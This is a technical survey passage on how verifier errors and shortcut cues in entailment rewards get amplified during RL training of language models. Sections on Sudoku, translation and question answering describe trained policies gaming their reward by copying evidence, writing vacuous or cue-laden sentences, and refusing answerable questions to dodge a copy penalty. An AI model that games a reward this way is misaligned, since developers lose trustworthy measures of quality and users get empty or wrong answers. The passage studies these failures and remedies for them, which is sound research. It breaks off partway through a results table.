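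To exploit a verifier during training, a policy needs the verifier to accept false claims. Universal triggers, which use the same words for every claim, rarely cause this. But a policy can read the evidence and reuse its words in each claim, so it could still exploit a verifier that relies on word overlap.

Outside attackers can also alter the claim, the evidence or both. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) describe these attacks in their survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* and note that researchers lack a common framework for evaluating them.

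### Choosing which failures to train on

Each confirmed error in ANLI took several minutes of human work. *Learning What to Fail On*, by Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), replaces the workers with language models and adapts to the NLI model's current mistakes. The system has Llama 4 Scout write hypotheses for a given premise and label. It keeps those that the NLI model misclassifies and whose intended label three other language models unanimously confirm. It then groups these failures by similarity, so negation errors, for example, may form one cluster and mismatched names another.

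A bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the payoffs, decides which clusters to use for retraining. It bases the choice on statistics such as the cluster's size, the NLI model's average loss on it, and the payoff from similar clusters in the past. After each round of retraining, the bandit receives the payoff

G = Δ_rob − β_f · Δ_forget − β_c · Δ_cost

where Δ_rob is the gain in accuracy on a set of hard examples, Δ_forget is the loss of accuracy on ordinary ones, and Δ_cost is the share of the budget for new examples that the round used up. The two β values set the weight of the penalties. Suppose they are 1 and 0.01, and each round uses half the budget. A choice that gains three points on hard examples and loses one on ordinary examples has a payoff of 0.03 − 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.015. A choice that gains four points but loses three has a payoff of only 0.005.

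The method raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-base on SNLI from 88.5% to 92.6%. Choosing clusters at random gave 89.7%, and always choosing those with the highest loss gave 91.0%, so the bandit improved on the highest-loss rule by 1.6 points. On ANLI, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 81.0%. These ANLI figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. The starting model had trained only on SNLI but scored far higher than the larger RoBERTa of Nie and colleagues, so the two studies must have selected or scored the examples differently.

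Kazoom and colleagues also offer a proof that training on failures weakens shortcuts, but it assumes most of what it needs to show: that the failures, on average, do not push the model towards the shortcut. Their experiments do not test whether shortcuts weaken, because they measure accuracy on general benchmarks and not on tests of a single cue. Requiring the three judges to be unanimous keeps out wrong labels, but it also discards every correctly labelled example that any one judge gets wrong. The NLI model is therefore not trained on examples that both it and a judge get wrong.

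### Which cues have faded

The clearest example of a shortcut that weakens in larger models is accepting a claim because it contains the same words as the premise, even when their order changes the meaning. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava found that an ordinary BERT model got only 10% of HANS's lexical-overlap counterexamples right, 1% of the subsequence ones and 5% of the constituent ones. In 2024, GPT-4 got all of the lexical-overlap counterexamples right, but it accepted about a quarter of the false subsequence claims, and an irrelevant negation sharply reduced its accuracy.

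More recent models also detect most changed numbers, even when the rest of the claim matches the evidence. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered the numbers in real claims that fact-checkers had rated true. GPT-5 accepted 76% of the original claims, but 11% when a random number of the same length replaced the correct one. When the wrong number was written in words, GPT-5 accepted 14% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini accepted 43%.

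Other changes to numbers still caused errors. GPT-5 accepted 67% of claims with a minus sign added to a percentage, although this test had only 51 claims and a reader might take some of the minus signs for clumsy formatting. It also accepted 80% of claims when "#" signs hid the digits. Aarnes and Setty count these claims as false, but the evidence can't refute a number that is hidden. A verifier should probably call such a claim unsupported, but that answer was not available.

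The table brings together the main test sets and methods, including those from earlier sections.

| Set or method | How it finds examples | Cues tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Templates | Word overlap and its special cases | BERT still accepts at least 90% of the false claims in 2026 |
| Stress tests | Edits to existing pairs | Negation, overlap, length, opposites, numbers | Added negation cost models of 2018 an average of 23 points |
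| Shortcut Suite | Templates and edits | HANS heuristics, negation, position, style | GPT-4 handles swapped words but scores 54% with an irrelevant negation |
| *NumPert* | Edits to real claims | Altered numbers | GPT-5 accepts 11% of random numbers and 67% of wrong signs |
| FEVER Symmetric | Balanced pairs | Claim-only cues | BERT scores 58%, against 86% on FEVER |
| VitaminC | Revised evidence | Claim-only cues, insensitivity to small changes | A FEVER model changes its verdict in 56% of cases |
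| Adversarial NLI | People who see the model's answers | Whatever the workers find | From 54% for RoBERTa in 2019 to 78% for Grok 4.7 in 2026 |
| Universal triggers | Gradient search | Single words in the claim | Accuracy on entailed SNLI pairs falls to nearly zero |
| Failure-mode bandit | Language models and the current errors | Whatever the generator finds | Retraining raises SNLI accuracy from 88.5% to 92.6% |

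The evidence on negation and subsequences in large models dates from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 may have overcome both.

### From a test score to a training run

A fixed test set can only check for cues that its designers knew about or happened to include. Automatic discovery is not yet a dependable alternative. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a system that looks for shortcuts without human guidance. In MultiNLI, it confirmed some stylistic cues but never proposed word overlap, the best-known shortcut in the dataset, because its word statistics describe single sentences and overlap is a relation between two. It detected that contradictions contain more negation words, but no negation cue passed all of its checks.

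A good score may also reflect training on similar examples, as BERT's score on HANS did after it was trained on examples from the same templates. Later models may have been trained on HANS itself. Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. When Aarnes and Setty included altered claims in the prompt, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 88% of the claims with a wrong sign, up from 59%. But it also accepted fewer of the unaltered true claims, 63% instead of 72%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rejecting more claims in general, which a test made only of false claims would not reveal.

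A bad score does not prove that a policy will find the error. Suppose a training run samples eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, for a total of 80,000. If one answer in 1,000 contains a type of claim that the verifier overrates, that type will appear about 80 times, and the algorithm may reinforce it each time. A strange string of words that has a one in ten million chance of appearing in any given answer has less than a 1% chance of appearing in the whole run. These odds can change as the policy changes, and a test set does not measure them. VitaminC's 56% is a rate for pairs that people built to be difficult. The rate of wrong rewards in a training run could be much lower, or higher if the policy drifts towards such claims.

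## How optimization amplifies a small verifier error

A verifier can be wrong about one type of claim and right about nearly everything else. How common that type becomes during training depends on how often the starting policy produces it, how much extra reward it earns, and how strong the KL penalty is. In an idealized case, a short calculation shows how common it would become.

### From a bonus to a habit

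For a single prompt, the training objective with a KL penalty of strength β can be rewritten as

E[r] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

where

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term β · log Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible policy is π* itself. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales.

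Suppose that a feature of the answer, such as a stock phrase, adds a constant bonus d to the reward, and that answers with and without it otherwise earn the same rewards. Then

odds after training = odds before training × exp(d/β)

where the odds of a feature with probability p are p/(1 − p). If 1% of the starting policy's answers have the feature, the odds are 1 to 99. With a bonus of 0.4 and β = 0.1, training multiplies them by e⁴, or about 55, and the feature's share rises to 36%. Halving β to 0.05 squares the multiplier, to about 2,980, and the share rises to 97%.

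The penalty explains the difference. A policy that always used the feature would have a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be 0.46, which is more than the bonus, so the best policy uses the feature only some of the time. At β = 0.05 the penalty would be 0.23, which is less than the bonus, so the best policy uses it nearly all the time.

A bonus of 0.4 is realistic for a verifier with a claim-only cue. In the earlier illustration with the logarithmic reward, the cue added 0.43 to the reward for a claim with little support and 0.05 for a well-supported one. At β = 0.1, a cue that starts at 1% would rise to over 40% in the first case and to 1.6% in the second. It would therefore spread mostly through the least-supported claims.

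If the reward is the support rate, the share of sentences the verifier accepts, a cue that gets one more sentence in ten accepted raises the reward by 0.1. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.04, the value Pham and colleagues use, a cue that appeared in 1% of responses would then appear in 11%. GRPO also rescales the rewards, which can make the increase larger.

The calculation assumes that the bonus is the same every time. If the verifier's errors varied randomly with each evaluation, no feature would benefit from them on average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that real errors can be persistent. For example, the test suites used as rewards for programming tasks accept the same wrong programs every time. A shortcut in an entailment model is also persistent. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) concludes that developers should reduce false acceptances in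 particular, since the exponential makes the policy very sensitive to them.

### Picking the best of many answers

Best-of-n selection uses the verifier without training the policy. The system samples n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. If every answer with a certain feature outscores every answer without it, the returned answer has the feature whenever at least one of the n samples does. The probability is

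1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A feature in 1% of answers then appears in the selected answer 15% of the time at n = 16, 47% at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256. Because only the ranking matters, a bonus of 0.001 has the same effect as a bonus of 0.4 if the answers otherwise tie, which can happen often when the reward is a support rate. The feature appears less often than this if other differences between answers sometimes outweigh the bonus.

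### When the bonus varies

Real cues rarely earn the same bonus in every answer. A more general result comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, who study why language models agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences. For any feature that an answer either has or lacks, they show that the ideal policy changes its share by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

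where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) among the starting policy's answers with and without the feature. The feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

When optimization is weak, the change in p is approximately p(1 − p)/β times the difference in average reward. This approximation quickly becomes inaccurate as optimization gets stronger. For the 1% feature with a bonus of 0.4 and β = 0.1, it gives a rise to 5%, but the exact figure is 36%. Under strong optimization, a few answers with very high rewards can also dominate m₁, so a feature that lowers the average reward may still become more common.

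To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. As n grew, best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

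The theory assumes that training reaches the ideal policy exactly, and its explanation of the bias also assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data. Real training stops earlier and updates one network for all prompts at once, so the formulas describe the policy that training is moving toward more than the policy at a given step.

Some evidence from robotics suggests that the approach can still predict real training runs. *CriticHack* (2026) compares the average reward of a behaviour with the overall average, using only what the robot does before training. In one group of experiments, in which a robot sometimes handled the wrong object, this difference had a correlation of 0.80 with how much that mistake grew or shrank. A standard measure of how accurately the reward separates successes from wrong-object attempts had a correlation of only 0.10.

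### What exploitation requires

The starting policy must already produce the relevant answers at least occasionally. The table shows what share of the ideal policy's answers have a given feature when the bonus is 0.4.

| Share before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 75% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 0.005% | 0.3% |

In practice the last row is probably too high, since a training run may never sample such an answer.

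Exploiting the error must also raise the reward more than honest improvement does. Suppose that 89% of the starting policy's answers are ordinary, 10% are better supported and get 0.3 more reward than ordinary ones, and the remaining 1% use a cue and get 0.4 more. To track the real goal as well, suppose that true quality is 0.5 for ordinary answers, 1 for better-supported ones and 0 for those that use the cue.

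| | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 89% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| Better-supported answers | 10% | 58% | 57% | 6% |
| Answers with the cue | 1% | 16% | 42% | 94% |
| Average extra reward | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Average quality | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.06 |

Better-supported answers gain the most at first because they start out ten times as common as answers that use the cue. As the penalty weakens, the larger bonus for using the cue outweighs that initial advantage. The reward rises throughout, while quality rises and then collapses. If an answer could both be better supported and use the cue, the two traits would not compete, so gains in support would not slow the spread of the cue.

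Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of rise and fall in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, where a small language model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. With an exact reward, the model kept improving. With a learned reward model, it improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting accuracy, because it had begun to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. These runs had no KL penalty. In other runs, a strong penalty held back learning and a weak one did not prevent the fall.

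Finally, the feature spreads only if nothing else in the reward cancels the bonus. If a second term subtracts 0.3 from the reward of every answer with the feature, the net bonus is 0.1, and at β = 0.1 the share of such answers rises from 1% to only 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps a feature from spreading, which equals the bonus when the bonus is constant, but they have not tested it in a training run. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a reliable detector for the feature, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

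### Verifier errors and incomplete goals

The same arithmetic applies to verifier errors and incomplete rewards, but the two problems have different remedies. Suppose a user asks whether a drug reduces deaths, and the evidence is "The trial enrolled 400 patients. The drug did not reduce deaths." If the verifier accepts "The drug reduced deaths", it has made an error. If it accepts "The trial enrolled 400 patients", it is correct, but the claim does not answer the question. The reward is incomplete because it measures support but not relevance.

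A better verifier does not solve the second problem, just as it would not fix FactGRPO's off-topic statements. It could increase the share of useless claims, because false claims would no longer earn reward. The developer has to change what the reward measures, for example by adding a term for relevance.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar distinction for rewards based on a list of criteria. In one case, the verifier used in training marks a criterion as met, but stronger verifiers mark it as not met. In the other, even strong verifiers prefer an answer when they follow the list, but judges without the list rate that answer worse overall.

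Whether a wrongly accepted answer counts as a verifier error or a reward specification error depends on what the developer asked the verifier to check. In the experiments of *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, language models had to find a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east". After training, they instead listed the correct label for each train, and the verifier accepted this because it checked only the labels. The paper calls these acceptances false positives, but one could also say that the verifier checked the labels correctly and the reward left out the requirement to state a rule.

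### Sudoku and translation

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) traced several errors from a reward's training data to the trained policy. They used Sudoku for part of the work because a program can check exactly which outputs are right. They wrote each grid as a line of 81 numbers, gave the policy the first 36 to 80, and had it write the rest. The reward was a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the completed grid was valid.

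In the first experiment, the classifier's data consisted of a million grids, half of them labelled valid. The researchers had mislabelled 500 invalid grids (0.05% of the data) as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the data did. The classifier scored 99.3% on its test set, but it accepted every one of 1,000 complete invalid grids that ended in 7.

After training against this classifier, the policy earned a reward above 0.8, and about 85% of its outputs ended in 7. The share of valid outputs stayed below 15% throughout training. A model trained to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The bad grids made up only 0.1% of what it imitated, so they did little harm.

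Pang and colleagues ran two more versions without any mislabelled grids.

| Flaw in the classifier's data | Test accuracy | Reward the policy earned | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 invalid grids ending in 7 count as valid | 99.3% | Above 0.8 | Under 15% |
| Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | 0.96 on average in the first 1,500 steps | 7% in the first 1,500 steps |
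| Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | Above 0.8 | Under 10% |

The second version most resembles the cues in entailment data, because the labels are right and a surface feature happens to predict them. Invalid outputs averaged 0.670 with a repeated number and 0.983 without one, while valid outputs averaged 0.999. Avoiding repetition therefore added about 0.31 to the score, and getting the whole grid right added only 0.016 more. If these bonuses were constant, training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of avoiding repetition by 23 and the odds of a correct grid, among outputs without repetition, by 1.2.

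In the third version, the classifier was trained only on grids that ended in 1. It wrongly accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings, but only one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1.

The researchers planted the flaws in the Sudoku data, but they also found one that occurred naturally in translation. They trained a classifier on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors, and used it to reward a translation model for each word. The experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") as free of error, probably because an ellipsis is hard to get wrong. During training, the share of the model's translations with an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. The model's BLEU score, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, was 23.1 before this training and never exceeded 21.0 afterwards.

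In other runs, the model relied on different cues. In one, it inserted the word "conduct" where it made no sense, as in "the many persons have been able to conduct attention". "Conduct" made up only 0.01% of the words in the classifier's data, but about 95% of its occurrences were free of error. In another run, the phrase "in accordance with" became common. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning such words one by one would only drive the model to cues that are harder to spot.

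In a further experiment, Pang and colleagues used a verifier much like the ones in this report. They trained a policy to write a summary that follows from every article in a group, with a reward from a faithfulness classifier that was 79% accurate. The classifier's training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens. After the policy was trained, more than 90% of its summaries had at most two tokens. Pang and colleagues concede that an article may technically entail such a summary, so the problem is at least partly that the goal was incomplete.

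All of these models are small. The Sudoku policy has 43,000 parameters, and the researchers chose its KL penalty to give the highest reward, which makes exploitation more likely. They set out to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. In another translation experiment, though, a large KL penalty did not stop the model from repeating itself. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant a flaw in a language-model judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They combine a sound judge with one they biased towards answers that praise themselves, so they can see when a policy begins to exploit the bias.

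### Which rewards are hackable

Given these failures, a developer might want a reward that no policy can exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what this would require. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its average measured reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

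Moving from π′ to π raises the measured reward but lowers the true reward. In the example with three types of answers, this happens when β decreases from 0.1 to 0.05.

Leaving something out of a reward does not always make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that has to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the measured reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the two rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite ways. If the measured reward counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the reverse.

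The robot in this example chooses among eight fixed plans. For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable reward exists. But if the policy can also choose at random, with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because mixing a good policy with a bad one in varying proportions produces every level of reward in between. If another policy falls at even slightly different points on that scale under the two rewards, some mixture lies between those points, and the two rewards rank that mixture and the other policy in opposite orders.

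The theorem assumes a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A language model samples its words, so in practice any imperfect verifier gives a hackable reward, whether its accuracy is 70% or 99.9%. The definition therefore cannot help a developer choose between verifiers. It also counts pairs of policies that no training run would reach, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked.

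*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. The measured reward must correlate with the true reward in the starting policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. By this standard, a policy in the three-answer example is hacking only if its quality falls below the initial 0.55. The policy at β = 0.02 is hacking, but the one at β = 0.05 is not, even though its quality is lower than at β = 0.1.

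### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move but does not always limit the damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. Their results depend on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows.

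Suppose a policy's answers have an error above some large number t with probability c/t. These answers alone add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average error. If errors are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence needed for this shrinks towards zero as t grows. A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the starting policy and no more utility than the starting policy had. This result requires that utility is not heavy-tailed.

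Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, weakening the penalty raises utility without limit, provided that utility has no upper bound. They tested two open reward models, and both appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for word sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only 0.03 in reward at most, despite a divergence of about 13.

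An entailment probability or a support rate cannot exceed 1, and the logarithm of a probability cannot exceed 0, so none of these rewards can produce the catastrophic case, which requires an unbounded reward. But a bounded reward can still do great harm, as the rise from 1% to 97% for a bonus of 0.4 shows.

The independence assumption is also unlikely to hold for a verifier with shortcuts, because its errors are concentrated in certain kinds of claims. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility, but occur only in mediocre answers. Selecting for very high rewards then picks mediocre answers with large errors, so utility ends up no better than average.

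### Cues learned from correct labels

A policy can pick up a cue even when every judgement it learns from is right. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, show this for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. They assume that the policy scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Some features determine its quality, and others are spurious, meaning that they only tend to accompany quality. With one feature of each kind, the weight that DPO gives to the spurious one is proportional to

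a · μₛ − b · μ_c

Here μₛ is the average amount by which preferred answers exceed rejected ones in the spurious feature, and μ_c is the same average for the real feature. The average squared difference in the real feature is a, and the average product of the differences in the two features is b. The weight is zero only if the two terms cancel. For example, if preferred answers tend to be longer, the policy will usually learn to favour length itself. More data of the same kind does not help, because it leaves these averages unchanged.

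The formula holds for small changes to the policy, but Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. In one test, a language model chose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the right choice, but irrelevant details such as lobby size were correlated with them in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on data similar to the training data, 74% when the researchers removed the correlation, and 64% when they reversed it. A post about the work, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, identifies the model as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is very small by current standards. It also reports that another network's accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed at about 25% as the number of training pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000.

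Moya and colleagues propose adding pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and labelling one of each pair as preferred at random. This raised hotel accuracy to 83% when the correlation was removed and 87% when it was reversed, with no loss on similar data. The method requires someone to recognize when two answers are equally good, and it does not correct a reward that favours the wrong answer.

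A developer who uses a verifier to choose the preferred answers for DPO could face both problems. The verifier's errors would put some cues into the labels, and the policy could learn others from pairs the verifier judged correctly.

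## Copying from the evidence

A sentence copied from the evidence is very likely to pass the verifier. A policy rewarded for supported sentences can therefore raise its score by copying more of its answer from the evidence. Researchers have seen this in training, although one well-known entailment reward improved accuracy and led to little copying.

### An entailment reward for news summaries

In 2023, Roit and colleagues trained a summarization model using the logarithm of the entailment probability as the reward. The policy and the verifier were both versions of T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters. The articles came from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories whose opening sentences serve as the reference summaries. An earlier study found that the rest of the article entails only about 20% of these sentences, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details.

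The table compares the model before this training with two trained policies. Three people judged each summary in a sample covering 100 articles. They had to answer "no" if the summary deviated even slightly from the article.

| | Before training | Stronger KL penalty | Weaker KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the verifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
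| Captures the main idea, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Summary words that occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

Under the weaker penalty, human raters found twice as many summaries fully supported as before, and they also rated the summaries as more concise. The verifier's figure for supported summaries was already far higher than the raters' before training, and training only widened the gap from 37 points to 38.

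Most raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from this policy. In 28 of these, the problem was a small addition, such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article did not mention his job. The verifier had accepted most of these summaries. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on information from pre-training, which would be attestation bias.

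The policy also used more of the article's words, but it did not copy long passages. Researchers measure such copying with density, which is the sum of the squared lengths of the fragments that a summary shares with the article, divided by the summary's length. A ten-word summary that shares one six-word fragment and two single words has a density of (36 + 1 + 1)/10 = 3.8. In the XSum runs, density rose only from 0.79 to 0.98. Dividing density by the share of the summary's words that occur in the article gives the average length of the fragment around a shared word, which grew from about 1.1 words to 1.3.

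Using more of the article's words can make a summary more accurate. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, sorted training examples by how many of the summary's words came from the source and trained a separate model on each quarter. None of the models was rewarded for accuracy. On news headlines, the model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source, and human judges called its output faithful 72% of the time. For the model that copied most, the figures were 87% and 89%. On how-to articles, the share of copied words rose from 81% to 90%, and the share of outputs judged faithful rose from 68% to 91%.

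At these rates, the six-point increase in the XSum runs would raise accuracy by about 3 to 16 points, but it rose by 29. The datasets differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that extra overlap explains only part of the improvement. Ladhak and colleagues recommend always comparing systems at the same level of copying. When they did so, earlier methods for making summaries more faithful did not consistently beat models that simply copied more.

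Training also made some summaries less informative. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict had changed during training, mostly from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, such as a time or place, and in 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one ("landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth"). The smallest policy they tried, with 220 million parameters, ended up writing summaries half as long as the references.

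### Copied, authored and vacuous sentences

Pham and colleagues report much more copying in a study from October 2026. Their policies answer a question from a handful of retrieved passages, and the prompt asks for a complete answer "in your own words". The reward is the support rate according to Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a verifier built for fact-checking, with a threshold of 0.5. They distinguish three kinds of sentence:

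- A copied sentence has at least half of its words in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages.
- An authored sentence is any sentence that falls short of this.
- A vacuous sentence is one that the verifier accepts even when it sees only the question instead of the passages. "The song was released" is vacuous as an answer to a question about a song.

They call an authored sentence grounded if the passages support it and it is not vacuous.

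Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a authored. If the verifier accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones, the reward is

R = (n_c · s_c + n_a · s_a) / n

Writing ρ for the share of copied sentences, n_c/n, turns this into

R = s_a + ρ · (s_c − s_a)

The reward therefore rises with copying whenever the verifier accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the verifier accepted 95.8% of the copied sentences and 84.7% of the authored ones from Qwen3.5-9B, one of the policies, before training. The expected reward is then R = 0.847 + 0.111ρ, where ρ is the share of sentences that are copied. Replacing one authored sentence with a copied one in a five-sentence answer raises the expected reward by 0.022. On ELI5, where people ask for simple explanations,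 the same change raises it by 0.042. In both cases the reward rises even though the remaining authored sentences are no more reliable.

The difference affected selection even before training. When Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and kept the one with the highest reward, the share of copied text rose for every model and dataset.

### Penalties that moved the problem

The table shows how training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward affected its results on ASQA. All figures except length are percentages. Exact match is the share of the reference short answers that appear in the model's answer. The vacuous column gives the share of supported authored sentences that the verifier also accepts from the question alone.

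| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO on pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 60 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

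Plain GRPO, without a KL penalty, brought the reward close to its maximum while the answers got worse. By the end of training, 81% contained no sentence the model had written itself, up from 15%. At 14 words, the answers also left out much of what the questions asked for.

The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. The formula for the ideal policy predicts more copying. At this penalty strength (β = 0.04), a difference of 0.111 in reward multiplies the odds of a fully copied answer, relative to a fully authored one, by e^2.8, or about 16. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, and this policy also raised its reward in other ways. Two Llama models copied more under the same penalty. For the smaller one, the share of copied words on ASQA rose from 49% to 58%.

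Some of the extra refusals were appropriate. Across all models and datasets, 79% of the refusals under the KL penalty were responses to questions that the passages did not answer, according to a judge model.

The copy penalty subtracts λ times the share of copied words from the reward. Pham and colleagues set λ to the difference in acceptance between copied and authored sentences on the training questions (0.071 for this model), so that copying would no longer raise the reward. A refusal contains no copied words and so avoids the penalty, and the policy came to refuse almost two thirds of the questions. According to the judge, the passages contained the answer to about 70% of all the questions, so at least half of the refusals were wrong.

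The verifier still accepted most of the refusals. Refusals made up 64.5% of the answers, so the average reward could reach 92% only if they averaged at least 88%. The verifier receives the passages and the sentence but not the question, so it cannot check whether the passages contain the answer.

DPO also increased copying, even when the two answers in each pair contained almost the same share of copied words and differed mainly in how well the passages supported them.

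Rewarding a policy for answers that the evidence supports does not always lead it to copy the evidence. Training with plain GRPO led Llama-3.1-8B to write stock sentences such as "A film was made", with hardly any copied text. Its reward reached 99.8%, but its exact match was 0.5%. An audit of the medical agent MedAgent-R1 by Chen and colleagues found little extra copying. Whether a policy learns to copy seems to depend on which high-scoring answers it already tends to write and on what else its reward includes.

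### One advantage for a whole answer

GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole answer, so whether training makes a sentence more or less likely depends on the sentences around it. Suppose the policy samples two answers of three sentences each. The passages support every sentence in answer A, but one sentence is copied from them. Answer B has two grounded sentences and one unsupported one. The rewards are 1 and 2/3, which standardize to advantages of +1 and −1. Training then makes the copied sentence in A more likely and both grounded sentences in B less likely. B would also have earned the full reward if it had left out its unsupported sentence.

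To see how common this is, Pham and colleagues computed the advantages for about 150,000 sentences from the untrained models. GRPO would have neither reinforced nor discouraged many of them, because the answer containing them scored exactly the group's average. Among the rest, it would have reinforced 72% of the copied sentences, 76% of the grounded ones, 59% of the vacuous ones and 21% of the unsupported authored ones.

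Grounded sentences thus did slightly better than copied ones, but a policy cannot be sure in advance that a sentence it writes will be grounded. Copying is safer, because across all authored sentences GRPO would have reinforced 61% of those it moved, compared with 72% for copied sentences.

### Credit for authored sentences

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence has to pass three tests:

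1. It must not be copied.
2. It must not be vacuous.
3. The verifier must give it a probability p of more than 0.5 that the passages support it.

A sentence that fails any test gets no credit. The others get

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

which is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.58 at p = 0.75, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. The policy therefore has a reason to write sentences that the verifier accepts with confidence.

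ASC then standardizes these credits the way GRPO standardizes rewards, but across all sentences in all sampled answers to the same question. In the example with answers A and B, if each grounded sentence earns a credit of 1, all four receive an advantage of +0.71, while the copied sentence and the unsupported sentence each receive −1.41. A sentence without credit always has the lowest advantage in its group, so training never reinforces it.

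The next table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over five datasets, three of which were not used in training. A separate judge model, Gemma-4-31B, labeled the unsupported authored sentences, and another held-out verifier counted the supported ones. The "sentence reward" also compares sentences with sentences, but it credits any sentence the verifier accepts.

| Training | Unsupported share of authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Refusals |
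|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 5% |
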